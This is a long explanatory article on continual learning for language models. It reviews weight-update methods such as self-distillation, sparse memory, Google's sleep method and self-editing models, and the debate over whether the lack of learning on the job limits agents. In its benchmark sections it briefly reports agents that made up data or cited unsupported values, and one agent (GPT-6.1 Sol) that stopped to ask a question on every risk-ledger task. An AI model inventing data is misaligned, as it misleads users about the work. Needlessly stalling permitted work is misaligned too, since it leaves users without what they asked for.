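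The method works better with larger models because the teacher depends on in-context learning, which larger models do better. On the chemistry questions, a model with 3 billion weights did worse with this method than with imitation, but the method was 4 points better than imitation at 7 billion weights and 7 points better at 14 billion. If this trend continues, the progress that improves in-context learning will also make weight updates safer.

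Self-distillation also suits models that reason at length before answering. Olmo-3-7B-Think, an open reasoning model, was trained on medical questions whose answers didn't include the reasoning. Imitation lowered its accuracy from 31.2% to 23.5% and shortened its average response from 4,612 tokens to 3,273. With self-distillation, its accuracy rose to 43.7% and its responses stayed nearly as long as before.

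Self-distillation took about 2.5 times as much computation as imitation and four times as long. The student sometimes copied quirks of the teacher's answers, such as opening with "Based on the text..." when there was no text. The method also had difficulty getting a model to reason at length if it didn't already, since this requires a large change in how the model answers. The model still lost some of its old abilities. The demonstrations came from experts, and Shenfeld and colleagues leave learning from flawed examples and ordinary conversations to future work.

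Others have begun to explain and adjust the method. *Learning without Overwriting* (2026) represents reasoning as paths through a graph. In that model, imitation drives the probability of old correct paths towards zero where they conflict with the new task, while self-distillation changes only a few points in the graph. *iSDFT* (2026) argues that the original method maximizes plasticity because it treats the teacher's answer as the complete solution at every token. Its version can control how much of the teacher's information the student takes in.

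### Writing to a few memory slots

Self-distillation still allows training to change weights throughout the model. In *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025) restricted which weights could change. Their model, built at Meta, has 1.3 billion weights and 22 layers. In one layer, a table of a million memory slots replaces the usual block of weights. For each token, the model searches the table in four ways, reads the 32 best matches from each search and combines their contents.

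The researchers first tried updating every slot that the new text used, but the model still forgot a lot. Some slots serve general purposes, such as grammar, and every kind of text needs them. They therefore trained only the slots that new text used often and other text used rarely. They gave each slot $i$ a score, using a formula from document search:

$$\text{score}(i)=\frac{c(i)}{\sum_j c(j)}\times\ln\frac{|B|+1}{n(i)+1}.$$

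Here $c(i)$ is the number of times the new text uses slot $i$, $|B|$ is the number of batches of ordinary text used for comparison (1,000 in this case), and $n(i)$ is the number of those batches that use the slot. A slot that accounts for 5% of the new text's reads but is used in all 1,000 batches scores 0, because $\ln 1=0$. A slot that accounts for only 1% of the reads but is used in nine batches scores $0.01\times\ln(1001/10)\approx0.046$, so it is a much better place to store the new fact.

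The main test taught the model 1,000 trivia facts one at a time, each in many paraphrases. The sparse method updated only the 500 highest-scoring slots for each batch. With this method, the model's score on a separate set of general questions fell by 11%, compared with 89% for ordinary fine-tuning of all the weights and 71% for low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains a small set of added weights. The sparse method learned at least as many of the new facts as the other two. In a second test, the model learned from 1,824 passages of Wikipedia, and the sparse method again forgot less than other methods that learned as much.

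The percentages exaggerate the absolute losses, because the ordinary small model started at only about 0.14 out of 1 on the general questions. The researchers used the optimiser (the rule that turns gradients into weight changes) that suited each method best, but the sparse method still forgot less when all three used the same one. The more important limitation is that the tests covered only facts, which a retrieval system can already look up. Lin and colleagues want agents to improve at skills such as programming, where the right answer is harder to look up, and they haven't shown that sparse updates can do this.

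Their results also complicate the KL account. A model that learns 1,000 unfamiliar facts must change its answers about them considerably, whichever weights store them. The sparse method and ordinary fine-tuning should therefore both have shifted the model's outputs on the new task considerably, yet the sparse method caused far less forgetting. This isn't a direct contradiction, because the researchers didn't measure KL divergence and the models' designs differed. But it suggests that which weights change can matter as well as how far the outputs shift. The rule that damage depends on overlap times error allows for both, since sparse updates reduce the overlap between old and new.

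Sparse memory finetuning requires a memory table, which most models don't have. *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026) describes a way to add sparse memory layers to standard open models after pre-training. The modified models learned trivia facts and kept more of their scores on other benchmarks than conventionally fine-tuned models did.

### Models that write their own training data

All these methods need someone to prepare the paraphrases, questions or demonstrations. SEAL, introduced by Adam Zweiger and colleagues in June 2025, has the model do this instead. As Behrouz and colleagues describe it, the model reads some material and writes several "self-edits", which are texts to train on. A separate copy of the model trains on each self-edit and is then tested. The self-edit gets a reward of 1 if the copy's score improves and 0 if it doesn't, and reinforcement learning then trains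 the model to write more self-edits that improve the score.

SEAL takes a lot of compute because it trains a copy of the model to test each self-edit, which limits how many it can try. The SEAL paper also reports that repeated updates can cause catastrophic forgetting. This isn't surprising, since self-edits still change the weights through ordinary fine-tuning. The reward favours self-edits that improve the score on the new material, which doesn't ensure that the model keeps its other abilities.

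Test-time training also changes weights while a model is in use. Before it answers, the model takes a few training steps on material in its input, such as the worked examples that accompany a puzzle. It usually discards the changes afterward, which protects the original weights but means that nothing it learned carries over to the next task. A system that kept the changes would face the same problem of forgetting as the other methods here.

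### Google's waking and sleeping models

Researchers at Google have tried to design a model that keeps some of what it learns in use. Their Nested Learning work of 2025 describes an ordinary language model as having only two speeds of memory. It soon loses the text in its context, and its weights never change. Their architecture, called Hope, fills the gap with a chain of blocks that update at different rates. Block $\ell$ collects corrections for $C_\ell$ steps and then applies them together:

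$$\theta^{(\ell)}\leftarrow\theta^{(\ell)}-\sum_{t=i-C_\ell}^{i}\eta_t\,g_t\qquad\text{whenever } i \text{ is a multiple of } C_\ell.$$

Here $\theta^{(\ell)}$ are the block's weights, $g_t$ is the correction calculated at step $t$, and $\eta_t$ is the step size. A fast block may update many times before the next block updates once, so the slower block can keep information longer.

According to Behrouz and colleagues, who include some of the same researchers, this delays forgetting but doesn't prevent it. The blocks have a fixed capacity, and all of them can reach an update at the same moment. Their newer method therefore adds a sleep phase, in which the model stops taking in new text and moves recent knowledge into fresh weights. This happens whenever a fast block is due to update, in three steps:

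1. The system calculates the fast block's new weights but doesn't apply them yet.
2. It adds a small, unused set of weights, called an expert, to the next slower block. It trains only this expert, so that the model with the fast block's new weights answers as the model did before the update.
3. It applies the fast block's new weights and clears the temporary experts that the block had received in earlier sleeps, so that it can use their space again.

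This distillation lets the slower block take over what the fast block is about to lose. The other weights stay frozen during the second step, so storing the new knowledge doesn't overwrite the old. The researchers found that distillation alone left the student model poor at using its new knowledge, so they added reinforcement learning. The student completes the beginnings of texts written by the earlier model and earns a reward based on how closely its wording and meaning match the original.

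The model then "dreams" by writing practice texts about recent material, with an extra random expert active at each layer to mix in unrelated knowledge. The system keeps the texts that seem most likely to change the model usefully, plus a few random ones for variety. It then rewards those that improve a test score, as SEAL does.

The June 2026 paper tested the memory part of sleep on text classification, with new categories arriving in stages. It used Llama models of about 3 and 8 billion weights. On three data sets, Hope with sleep was more accurate than elastic weight consolidation, in-context learning and Hope without sleep. Adding more stages of consolidation also improved results on tests of long documents.

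Google publicised the method in a blog post on 27 October 2026. According to Search Engine Journal, the post includes an experiment with Qwen models of 1.7 and 8 billion weights. In one test, the models learned to translate into a series of languages they had never encountered. Models using ordinary fine-tuning or in-context approaches forgot the earlier languages, while the sleeping model's scores hardly dropped. The sleeping model also learned facts from documents better than an earlier self-editing method did. The post doesn't give the amount of computing a sleep cycle takes, and nobody outside the team has replicated the results.

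The researchers suggest building the fresh weights into the model from the start and hiding them until they are needed, because adding weights to a running system is awkward. This makes the supply finite. Clearing the fast blocks recovers some space, but the slower blocks keep the experts they have gained. A model that slept every night for years would eventually have to expand or discard some of what it had learned, and the tests so far are too short to show how well it would perform.

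Search Engine Journal points out that a mistake also becomes harder to correct after sleep, because it is then stored in the weights rather than in temporary memory.

### Teaching a model the news of 2034

Researchers at the Georgia Institute of Technology tested how models learn new facts by inventing events that no model could have read about. Their collection, ParallelEvents, contains 41 scenarios set between 2030 and 2035, with more than 24,000 people, places and other items, according to the business publication Inc. Russia. In one scenario, Brazil wins the 2034 football World Cup, and in another, a typhoon strikes Japan in 2032.

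Their method, Synapse, uses a separate language model to write news articles, questions, and examples of right and wrong answers about these events. The model being updated then trains on this material, learning to answer questions, work out consequences, and decline to answer when it doesn't have enough information. With Llama 3.1, accuracy rose to 73.67%, compared with 63.32% for one of the best alternative methods. With Gemma 3, Google's open model, it reached 79.07%, compared with 53.73%. The advantage was largest on questions that required connecting several events.

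The updated models were less reliable with exact numbers, such as the wind speed of an invented hurricane, and looking these up in a database still worked better. The researchers therefore suggest using both methods. They haven't tested Synapse on a continuing stream of real news. The results show that a model can reason with facts added by training, but they give little evidence of what happens after fifty batches.

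### A model that edits itself

All the methods so far use gradients to calculate how each weight should change. In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, a preprint from November 2026, Fan, He and colleagues blocked gradients and had the 27-billion-weight version of Qwen3.5 edit its own weights by reasoning about which changes to make. Earlier that month, researchers at MIT had asked GPT-6 Astra to edit a much smaller model. According to The Rio Times, GPT-6 Astra changed 0.016% of the weights and raised the smaller model's score on 500 maths problems from 7.9% to 48.1%.

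The model received its graded answers to practice problems and could write code that read and changed its weights. It could run itself up to 20 times to inspect its internal activity or to compare the edited and unedited versions on the same problems. It could then submit its edit or withdraw it.

In one session, it noticed that 80.5% of its answers reached the length limit before they finished, although 96% of the finished ones were correct. It compared its internal activity on finished and unfinished answers, found a direction $u$ along which they differed, and weakened what one early layer wrote in that direction by 5%:

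$$W\leftarrow W-0.05\,uu^{\mathsf T}W.$$

If $u$ were the first coordinate of the internal state, this edit would shrink the first row of the weight table $W$ by 5% and leave the other rows unchanged. The model had already tested similar changes in later layers, and they made it worse. This edit raised its accuracy on 490 new problems from 57.2% to 58.3%, a small but statistically significant gain.

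In later sessions, the researchers tested each proposed edit once on held-out problems and gave the model the result before it decided whether to submit. In eight such sessions, the model withdrew five edits and submitted three, which improved accuracy by 0.5, 4.0 and 6.6 points. The best edit brought accuracy to 63.8%. It made the same change to a timing setting in many layers, and after this change fewer answers reached the length limit.

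The preprint describes the model in use as only getting better over the eight sessions, but each session began from the original weights. Each submitted edit replaced the previous one, so the three gains don't accumulate. The experiment therefore shows that the model could find a useful change more than once, but not that it can keep improving on its own changes, which continual learning would require.

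The improvement is also narrow. The model mostly learned to finish answers it could already work out, and gained no new knowledge about maths. A company could have gotten some of the same benefit by allowing longer answers, but that would take extra computation for every question, which the edit avoids.

Fan and colleagues also gave the model a damaged copy of itself. They had replaced eight rows of one weight table with strong random noise, and the copy then answered no maths problems correctly. They told the model only that some values were corrupt. It found the damaged table by looking for unusually large weights, then limited the extreme values there and in 19 other tables. This raised the copy's accuracy to 33.0%, compared with 58.5% for the undamaged model. Limiting the values in the damaged table alone would have raised it to 55.0%, so the unnecessary changes to the other tables prevented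 much of the recovery.

The repaired copy recovered 83% of the original's accuracy on six sets of image problems, although the model had tested its repair only on text. But a block of noise is much easier to find than the cause of a subtle mistake the model makes at work. The 4- and 9-billion-weight versions of Qwen3.5 made random changes that broke them, and the 2-billion-weight version made no edit. Fan and colleagues take this as evidence that the ability emerges with scale, but four models from one family are a small sample.

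### How many updates in a row?

The largest models in these tests received the fewest successive updates, and the longest sequence used the smallest one.

| Method | Model size (weights) | Updates in sequence | Old abilities afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning (*RL's Razor*) | 3 billion | One task | Almost unchanged |
| Self-distillation (Shenfeld and colleagues) | 7 billion | Three skills | Skills kept, some general loss |
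| Sparse memory (Lin and colleagues) | 1.3 billion | 1,000 facts | Down 11% on general questions |
| Sleep (Behrouz and colleagues) | 1.7 to 8 billion | A series of languages | Almost no drop in translation |
| Self-editing (Fan and colleagues) | 27 billion | None built on another | Gains measured on maths |

The sleep and sparse-memory experiments come closest to classical continual learning, because the researchers made updates one after another and tested what the model retained. But the experiments covered much less material than a job would. The self-distillation test used 200,000 tokens about natural disasters, about a sixtieth of the 12 million that a person might hear or read in six months at work.

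Independent comparisons could also be less favourable than the inventors' own tests. In the Wikipedia test described in the opening section, a model trained with a related method lost about half its score on unchanged facts between the first update and the third. The test used different data and a different measure, so it doesn't refute the self-distillation results, but it shows that training a model to stay close to its earlier answers doesn't guarantee that it will remember them.

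It is also unclear how far a model drifts over many small updates. *RL's Razor* measured the divergence after one new task. A hundred updates could each change the model only slightly but together move it far from the original, especially if they all pushed in the same direction. Keeping each new version close to a fixed original would limit this drift but leave less room to learn.

Reinforcement learning is already standard in training models before release, and Cursor also uses it to update Composer after release. Composer trains on its own edits, the kind of training that *RL's Razor* found least damaging. At one update every five hours, Cursor would produce about 1,750 versions a year if it never paused, more than any sequence in the table. Cursor tests each version, but its published results describe how users responded to the edits, so outsiders can't tell how much Composer forgets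 over a long series of updates.

The other methods are at an earlier stage. Google's post on sleep doesn't mention deployment or name any Google models that might use the method, and Search Engine Journal describes the method as research rather than a product. The sparse-memory and self-distillation papers report experiments on open or purpose-built models.

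## Does the lack of learning on the job hold back useful agents?

Most methods for updating weights are still research, so the agents that companies use run on frozen weights. Patel thinks this is the main reason agents can't yet do whole jobs. Others think agents fall short because they get confused and make mistakes, or because firms and users haven't adapted to them. Since Patel made his case in June 2025, models with frozen weights have become able to do much longer tasks, so the lack of learning on the job was probably not the main obstacle to self-contained work. There is less evidence about whole jobs, because few tests include what an employee learns over months in one workplace.

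### The argument of June 2025

Patel published his argument on the website of the Dwarkesh Podcast (2025). By his own estimate, he had spent over a hundred hours building tools on language models for his production work. He asked models to make automatic transcripts readable, pick out clips to post, and write essays with him passage by passage. These tasks are short and begin and end with text, so they ought to suit a language model. He rated the models five out of ten at them. His reasoning has four steps:

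1. People are useful at work mainly because they build up context, examine their failures and make small improvements as they practise. Their raw intelligence matters less.
2. A user can teach a model only through written instructions, and the model loses whatever it picked up in a session when the session ends.
3. Written instructions can't carry most of what a worker learns from experience.
4. A model therefore stays roughly as good as it was on the first day. It can do many parts of a job passably but can't fill the job.

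He concluded that if AI progress stopped, less than a quarter of white-collar jobs would disappear. Claude 4 Opus could already rewrite his transcripts, but he still paid a person to do it because the person would learn his preferences. He also didn't think stodgy management explained why the largest American companies weren't transforming their work with these models.

Patel knew that developers can fine-tune models with reinforcement learning, but he thought this was nothing like how people learn. His editors became very good by noticing small things and thinking about what the audience liked, without anyone building a practice environment for each part of their work.

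Patel was answering Trenton Bricken, an Anthropic researcher who had appeared on the podcast with his colleague Sholto Douglas. Bricken had said that even if progress stalled completely, we should expect white-collar tasks to be automated within five years, because they were so valuable and data on them was so easy to collect. Patel replied that more data would let models do more subtasks but would not let them work as employees do.

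Bricken was talking about tasks and Patel about employment, so their claims conflict less than they seem to. Suppose ten analysts each spend 60% of their time on tasks an agent can do and 40% on work that requires knowing the firm. No agent could do any analyst's whole job, but the remaining work adds up to only four full-time jobs, so a firm that divided the work differently and didn't want more of it done could employ four analysts.

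Patel's figure for employment therefore also depends on firms being unable to separate the work that needs experience from the rest. This is true of his transcripts, where his taste affects every sentence, but it seems less true of processing invoices. Both men also imagined a halt in progress that hasn't happened, so later events can't show directly which of them was right.

### What can a saxophonist put in writing?

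The third step of the argument rests largely on an analogy. A saxophone teacher lets a student make one attempt, sends her away at the first mistake, and writes down what went wrong. The next student reads the notes and tries to play Charlie Parker. When he fails, the teacher improves the notes for the student after him. Patel says no child would learn the saxophone this way, yet it is the only way users can teach a model. In August 2026, Patel went further, claiming that even an endless queue of beginners, each adding to the notes, could never write a text that let the next one play well on the first try.

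He is surely right about saxophones. A player needs fine control of breath, lips and fingers, and adjusts them by listening to the result. Reading a description of the right sound doesn't enable someone to make the movements. It is less clear how much office work is like this.

Facts and reasons are easy to write down. Patel complained that Claude Code would undo an optimisation he had worked hard on with it, because the session summary left out the reason for the optimisation. That reason would probably have fitted in a sentence, so the problem was the choice of what to include in the summary.

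Much of what people know about their workplace could also fit in a sentence, but nobody has written it down. Kevin Li, a co-founder of the start-up Devotion AI Labs, gave Tech.eu the example of a company with five conflicting data sources, only some of which its finance team trusts. A model can only guess which ones until somebody tells it, though the answer fits in a line of text. The difficulty is in realising that it needs to ask, and in knowing whom to ask.

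A reader commenting on the Dwarkesh Podcast essay described a designer who left his company, taking with him over 1,000 hours of conversations and undocumented knowledge of the team. The reader expected the replacement to need six to twelve months to become as productive. So people don't pass this knowledge on in notes either. But the replacement can rebuild it by working there, while a model with frozen weights can do so only as far as its notes and records allow.

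Taste is harder to classify. When Patel wrote an essay with a model, its suggestions for the first few paragraphs were bad. He then rewrote a paragraph himself and showed it to the model, and its next suggestions were good. He regretted that the model lost this understanding when the session ended, but he could have shown it the rewritten paragraph again next time. His example therefore suggests that samples of work can convey preferences that instructions can't, but it doesn't show how far this goes. His editors have learned from many episodes what holds an audience, and the gains that agents have made from their records in tests are mostly modest.

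The analogy also leaves out what a model already knows. The students have never touched a saxophone, whereas a model has trained on an enormous amount of code, correspondence and accounts. It is more like an experienced session musician who joins a new band and needs to learn the set list and the leader's habits. Agents can also pass on working programs, while a student can't pass on a finger movement. For example, an agent can save a script that formats the monthly report, and the next session can run it.

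Patel's claim can be stated more exactly. Let $R(\theta_0,s)$ be how well a model with frozen weights $\theta_0$ does a job when it has the text $s$ in front of it. The best that any text of up to $L$ tokens could achieve is

$$R^{*}(L)=\max_{|s|\le L}R(\theta_0,s).$$

Patel claims that for many jobs $R^{*}(L)$ stays below the level of an experienced employee, however large $L$ is. As with the memory tests, a poor result can't confirm this, because the notes may be bad, but a good enough result on a real job would refute it for that job. The claim is most plausible for skills that the model lacked at release and that nobody can turn into a program or a set of examples, such as judging which of two good drafts will hold an audience's attention.

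### Other explanations for weak agents

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, agreed with much of the essay in a reply, and he too doubted that AI would automate white-collar work on a massive scale without further progress. But he thought something other than the lack of learning on the job limited AIs on most useful tasks. In software engineering, AIs working alone couldn't match a person given three hours, and he thought this was usually because they were bad agents or "generally dumb/confused".

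The three hours matter to his argument because a newcomer can't learn much about a workplace in that time. If an agent still does worse than the newcomer, it must be missing something other than six months of experience. The inference is weaker if the person already knows the code, since some of their advantage then comes from learning on the job.

Greenblatt also noted that few companies were trying elaborate ways of training models during use, and guessed that they had easier improvements to make elsewhere. This is weaker evidence, because the cost of serving private weights and the need to protect customers' data would also discourage them. Cursor has since begun such training.

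He accepted that learning might be the limit for Patel's podcast tasks, but he thought simple fine-tuning with a little reinforcement learning would solve the problem, and that nobody had yet made this easy to use.

Part of the disagreement is about what "intelligence" means. Patel contrasted raw intelligence with the ability to improve through practice, but Greenblatt pointed out that people often count fast learning on the job as part of intelligence. He distinguished intelligence with short feedback loops, which IQ tests measure, from intelligence with long ones. The two go together in people, but AIs are relatively worse at the second. Someone who counts both as intelligence could describe Patel's 5/10 assistant as not intelligent enough.

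Miessler (2025), in *Why Dwarkesh Is Wrong About AGI*, blamed Patel's results on how he used the tools. He thought Patel's hundred hours were far too few, since most people he knew in AI spent that long with the tools every week or two. Because Patel's preferences were lost after each session, Miessler suspected that he was starting afresh in a chatbot each time, although products already had features for remembering preferences. This is partly unfair, because Patel's essay discusses Claude Code and its session summaries. But Patel relied only on his own experience and ratings, so a more skilled user might have got much better results from the same models.

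If that is true, models still differ from employees. A manager can train a new editor with ordinary feedback, without first spending thousands of hours learning how to give it.

Unreliability would hold agents back even if they could learn. If an agent gets each step right 98% of the time and can't recover from a mistake, it completes a 50-step job only 36% of the time ($0.98^{50}\approx0.36$). At 99.5% per step, it succeeds 78% of the time. A small improvement in accuracy can therefore make a useless agent useful, with no learning on the job. Results from Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1*, a set of 122 long professional tasks, suggest that agents often come close without finishing. The leading system, Gemini 4 Carbon, scored 77.4% but passed only 45.9% of the tasks.

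### Longer tasks with frozen weights

METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, measures an agent's 50% time horizon, which is the length of task it completes half the time. Task length is the time a skilled person needs. In *Time Horizon 1.1*, published in January 2026, METR estimated a horizon of 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from February 2025. In its May 2026 update, it estimated 16 hours or more for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, which is at least four doublings in little over a year.

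These figures are approximate. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, and in March 2026 it corrected its method, which lowered the figures for recent models by up to 20%. But such errors are far too small to explain the rise.

The models had frozen weights throughout, so learning on the job can't account for the improvement. It came from better training before release and perhaps from better scaffolding. This fits Greenblatt's view that agents were failing for reasons other than a lack of such learning. He had been talking about three-hour tasks, and within a year agents were succeeding at half of the tasks that take a person two working days.

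However, METR's tasks are mostly programming and research problems that a skilled person can start without knowing a particular organisation. An employee six months into a job has about 1,000 hours of experience there, and the next two days' work may depend on it. A long time horizon shows how much an agent can do without that experience, but not how well it would use it.

Developers improve their models partly by training them before release to use web browsers, spreadsheets and other office software. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel argued that this training counts against the idea that general intelligence is near. He reasoned that teaching models each program in advance is pointless if they will soon learn on the job by themselves, and that general intelligence isn't imminent if they won't.

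He overlooks the cost of learning. A person's skill stays with that person, but a developer can train a skill once and give it to every user, as Greenblatt had mentioned in his reply. Training in advance could therefore be worthwhile even for a model that could learn on its own. His argument is also about general intelligence, and an agent can be very useful without being generally intelligent.

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on 240 projects that people had been paid to do. Most came from freelancers on an online platform, in fields such as architecture, game development, design and data analysis. The projects took the freelancers 28.9 hours on average, with a median of 11.5. Each agent received the original brief and files, and human evaluators decided whether a reasonable client would accept its work as at least equal to the professional's.

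The best agent in October 2025, Manus, succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. Those it completed were mostly cheaper ones, worth $1,720 out of a total of about $144,000, or 1.2%. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 reached 15.8% in 2026 with stronger scaffolding. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* gives 16.1%. Either figure is more than six times Manus's success rate, but still leaves about five in six projects undone.

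### Why agents fail at realistic work

Mazeika and colleagues also recorded what was wrong with the agents' work in roughly 400 evaluations. The work was of poor quality in 45.6% of cases, incomplete in 35.7%, delivered in corrupt or unusable files in 17.6%, and inconsistent in 14.8%. Some work had more than one of these problems. One agent delivered an 8-second video instead of an 8-minute one. In other projects, a house looked different from one view to the next, or floor plans didn't match the client's sketches. Many agents couldn't check and correct their work, especially when that meant looking at a building or playing a game.

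Unfamiliarity with the client can't explain many of these failures, because the brief and files contained enough information to do each project, and the researchers excluded work that required talking to the client or working in a team. But the freelancers had worked an average of 2,341 hours on the platform and had presumably improved with practice, which a released model can't do. The failures may therefore reflect a lack of practice in the trade, which developers can supply in training, rather than a lack of experience at a particular workplace.

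Other comparisons found similar faults. In *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (2025), agents' success rates were 32.5–49.5% lower than those of people doing the same work. Some agents made up data to keep going, and some searched the web because they couldn't read the files a user had given them. In *EverydayBench* (2026), a test of 77 everyday digital tasks, two-thirds of the faults in the leading models' research were values that the cited page didn't support. Cheaper models more often left out something the user had asked for. A language model sorted these faults into types, so the proportions depend on its judgement.

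The failures in *AlphaEval* (2026), a test based on companies' production work, are more mixed. An agent that misidentified a company's industry carried the error into its estimate of the market, its choice of comparable firms and its analysis of competitors. No model reported the distressed sale of the start-up Robin AI, because ordinary searches mostly return success stories. When assessing job applicants, agents could extract qualifications but were poor at inferring soft skills. Agents scored two to three times higher on tasks with measurable criteria than on those that needed an overall judgement.

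Some reasonable analyses in *AlphaEval* lost marks because the next step in the company's process couldn't use their format. An employee would learn the right format after one or two rejections. An agent with frozen weights could also learn it if somebody put the right template in its instructions.

*π-Bench* (2026) comes closer to Patel's complaint, because its agents help people with long pieces of work over several sessions. Some agents treated a new message as a separate request even though it depended on an earlier session, and failed to use information they could have recovered. They often answered the visible request but missed preferences the user hadn't stated, or failed to ask a specific question when information was missing. Patel could reply that an employee wouldn't need to look up the earlier information, while Greenblatt could reply that a more competent agent would have done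 so.

In *AutoBuddy* (2026), agents work in a simulated workplace and must notice for themselves what needs doing. They typically found several requests but overlooked or misread one. They raised 1,663 false alarms in 51 runs and fully completed about half of the tasks they discovered. On three tasks involving a risk ledger, GPT-6.1 Sol stopped to ask a question every time and scored 0.2, while Claude Opus 5.5 earned full marks in all nine attempts. Since both models have frozen weights, the difference must come from how their developers trained them or from the software around them.

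The last column of the table gives rough judgements of which failures six months at one firm would prevent, which are not findings of the studies.

| Failure | Source | Would experience at the workplace help? |
|---|---|---|
| Corrupt files, missing parts, inconsistent drawings | Mazeika and colleagues | Little, since the agent needs to check its work |
| Invented data, unreadable input files | *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* | Little |
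| Figures that the cited page doesn't support | *EverydayBench* | Little |
| Early mistake spreading through an analysis | *AlphaEval* | Somewhat, if the industry is familiar |
| Format that the next step can't use | *AlphaEval* | Yes, and so would one written instruction |
| Poor overall judgement of job applicants | *AlphaEval* | Probably, if the agent learned how past hires turned out |
| Ignoring what an earlier session established | *π-Bench* | Yes, but better use of records might be enough |
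| Overlooking or misreading a request | *AutoBuddy* | Somewhat |

Learning on the job would probably not prevent most of the basic failures, so on these tests, being more careful would help an agent more than having experience. It is also harder to test for the failures that experience would prevent, because researchers would first have to simulate months of work.

In October 2025, the best agents in a simulated software firm completed only 30% of 175 tasks. An update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) attributed such results partly to AI systems' inability to build institutional knowledge as colleagues do. That explanation may be right, but a completion rate alone can't confirm it. To test it, researchers would need to measure how much agents gain from earlier work, as Continual Learning Bench does.

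### What the tests leave out

*Harder Than the Task* (Barres, Barton and colleagues, 2026) separates the technical difficulty of a task from its organisational difficulty. Its example is a human resources employee who must determine the official service dates of some staff after a merger. The calculation may be trivial, but the answer could depend on a handbook, the merger agreement, an outside consultant, a benefits administrator and former employees. Some sources may conflict, some information may be confidential, and a deadline makes it important to ask people in the right order.

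The researchers checked 522 prominent AI benchmarks for six organisational conditions, including scattered information, divided authority and circumstances that change during the work. Only 118 benchmarks, or 23%, were described as including any of them. In those, agents mostly had to follow a written policy or reconcile documents, and almost none involved working with colleagues. Two of the four researchers work for Mercor, which makes such benchmarks, so they have an interest in demand for new ones.

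This weakens the case against Patel. Most of the recorded failures come from tests in which knowledge of a particular workplace hardly matters, so those failures are bound to have other causes. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?*, took a similar view of three tests of paid work, including the Remote Labor Index. They expect agents that do better on these tests to be more useful in practice, but consider the tasks too self-contained to show that agents can do a profession's work from end to end.

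A task can be hard for organisational reasons without requiring experience, however. A capable newcomer could find the service dates by asking the right people and noticing when the sources disagree. Someone who had been through the previous merger would do it faster, because they would know which source to believe. Only that knowledge comes from learning on the job, so an agent could become much better at work inside organisations just by getting better at finding things out.

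### Company earnings

If agents could already do whole jobs, company accounts should eventually show it. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports a McKinsey survey of 1,719 people in May and June 2026. Among organisations with revenues of at least $1 billion, 40% were scaling up AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier, while the share among smaller organisations stayed at 22%. Although 80% of respondents said AI had improved their own productivity, 37% attributed at least some of their organisation's earnings before interest and taxes to AI, about the same as the year before.

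Patel's argument predicts something like this, since tools that help with parts of a job save people some time without replacing them. But there are several other possible explanations. The effect on earnings may take more than a year to appear. Operating costs may play a part, since about one respondent in five said these costs had limited their organisation's use of AI. The survey counts how many respondents report an effect, so a firm whose gains doubled would be counted the same as before. This way of counting probably isn't the whole explanation, because the share reporting large gains also stayed at about 6%.

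McKinsey's consultants blame slow organisational change. Nearly three-quarters of respondents in the group with large gains said their organisations had fundamentally redesigned workflows because of AI, compared with a quarter of the others. These firms can all buy much the same frozen models, so the difference suggests that how a company uses them matters. But the successful group has only 92 respondents, who judged their own organisations. Redesign may also follow from success, since a company whose first agents work well has more reason to reorganise around them.

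According to Tech.eu, the founders of Devotion AI Labs blame the same flat figure partly on models that don't learn. They say that a few experts hold much of a firm's know-how, and that users have to guide the models repeatedly, as they would new employees. Devotion sells models that learn from experts' corrections, and McKinsey sells advice on reorganising companies, so each has a commercial reason to prefer its own explanation. The survey results don't show which explanation is better, because the survey didn't compare agents that learn from their work with agents that don't.

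Employment has also changed less than managers expected. In 2025, 32% of respondents expected AI to reduce their organisation's workforce over the following year, but in 2026 only 14% said it had contributed to a reduction, and two-thirds reported little or no change. Some firms may be keeping people for reasons unrelated to ability. The reader who described the departing designer also pointed out that people accept responsibility for their decisions in ways that the law and colleagues recognise. A company may want a person to answer for a tax return even if an agent could learn on the job and prepare the return perfectly.

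## Will scale and scaffolding close the gap, and how have the forecasts fared?

By December 2026, larger models and better scaffolding had narrowed the gap between agents and employees but hadn't closed it. Most forecasts about learning on the job that gave a date haven't reached it yet. Some researchers expect present methods to close the rest of the gap. Others want a new way for machines to learn, and a few, now including Patel, think AI systems will soon be able to find one themselves.

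### Carrying on with present methods

Nathan Lambert, a researcher who writes the newsletter Interconnects, argued in *Contra Dwarkesh on Continual Learning* (2025) that continual learning as Patel describes it doesn't matter for the course AI is already on. He thinks today's systems already count as general intelligence, and he objects to measuring them against people. He thinks AI companies should improve the systems they have, just as engineers turned the Wright brothers' machine into an airliner without trying to build a bird. He expects more scaling to give them something "indistinguishable from how humans do it, for free".

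His confidence came partly from using these tools. He wrote that language models already pick up subtle context very quickly and that ChatGPT's memory feature had become far better for him. He also doubted that AI has to replace workers one for one, since it could help them instead. But Patel was estimating how many jobs AI could take over, and a tool that only helps people won't take over many, though the point may be good advice about products.

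Much of their dispute is over words. A reader of Interconnects pointed out that Patel uses "continual learning" for lasting changes to the weights, while Lambert's examples of memory are closer to in-context learning. Lambert also quoted the AI researcher François Chollet, who had asked Patel how learning on the fly differs from adapting to a new task. One difference is that learning lasts, whereas an assistant can adapt to a new task on Monday and lose the lesson by Friday.

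Dario Amodei of Anthropic was also optimistic in August 2025, when, according to Transformer, he said there was "some evidence" that continual learning was "not as difficult as it seems". His remark is weak evidence without a published result, especially since his company sells the models.

Greenblatt gave a more detailed reason for optimism in his reply on the Dwarkesh Podcast site. He thinks people learn on the job mostly by noticing that something went well or badly and then adjusting, through something like reinforcement learning in the brain. An AI could learn from the same two sources of feedback as a person, colleagues and its own judgement, so he sees no difference in kind, only two abilities at which AIs are currently worse.

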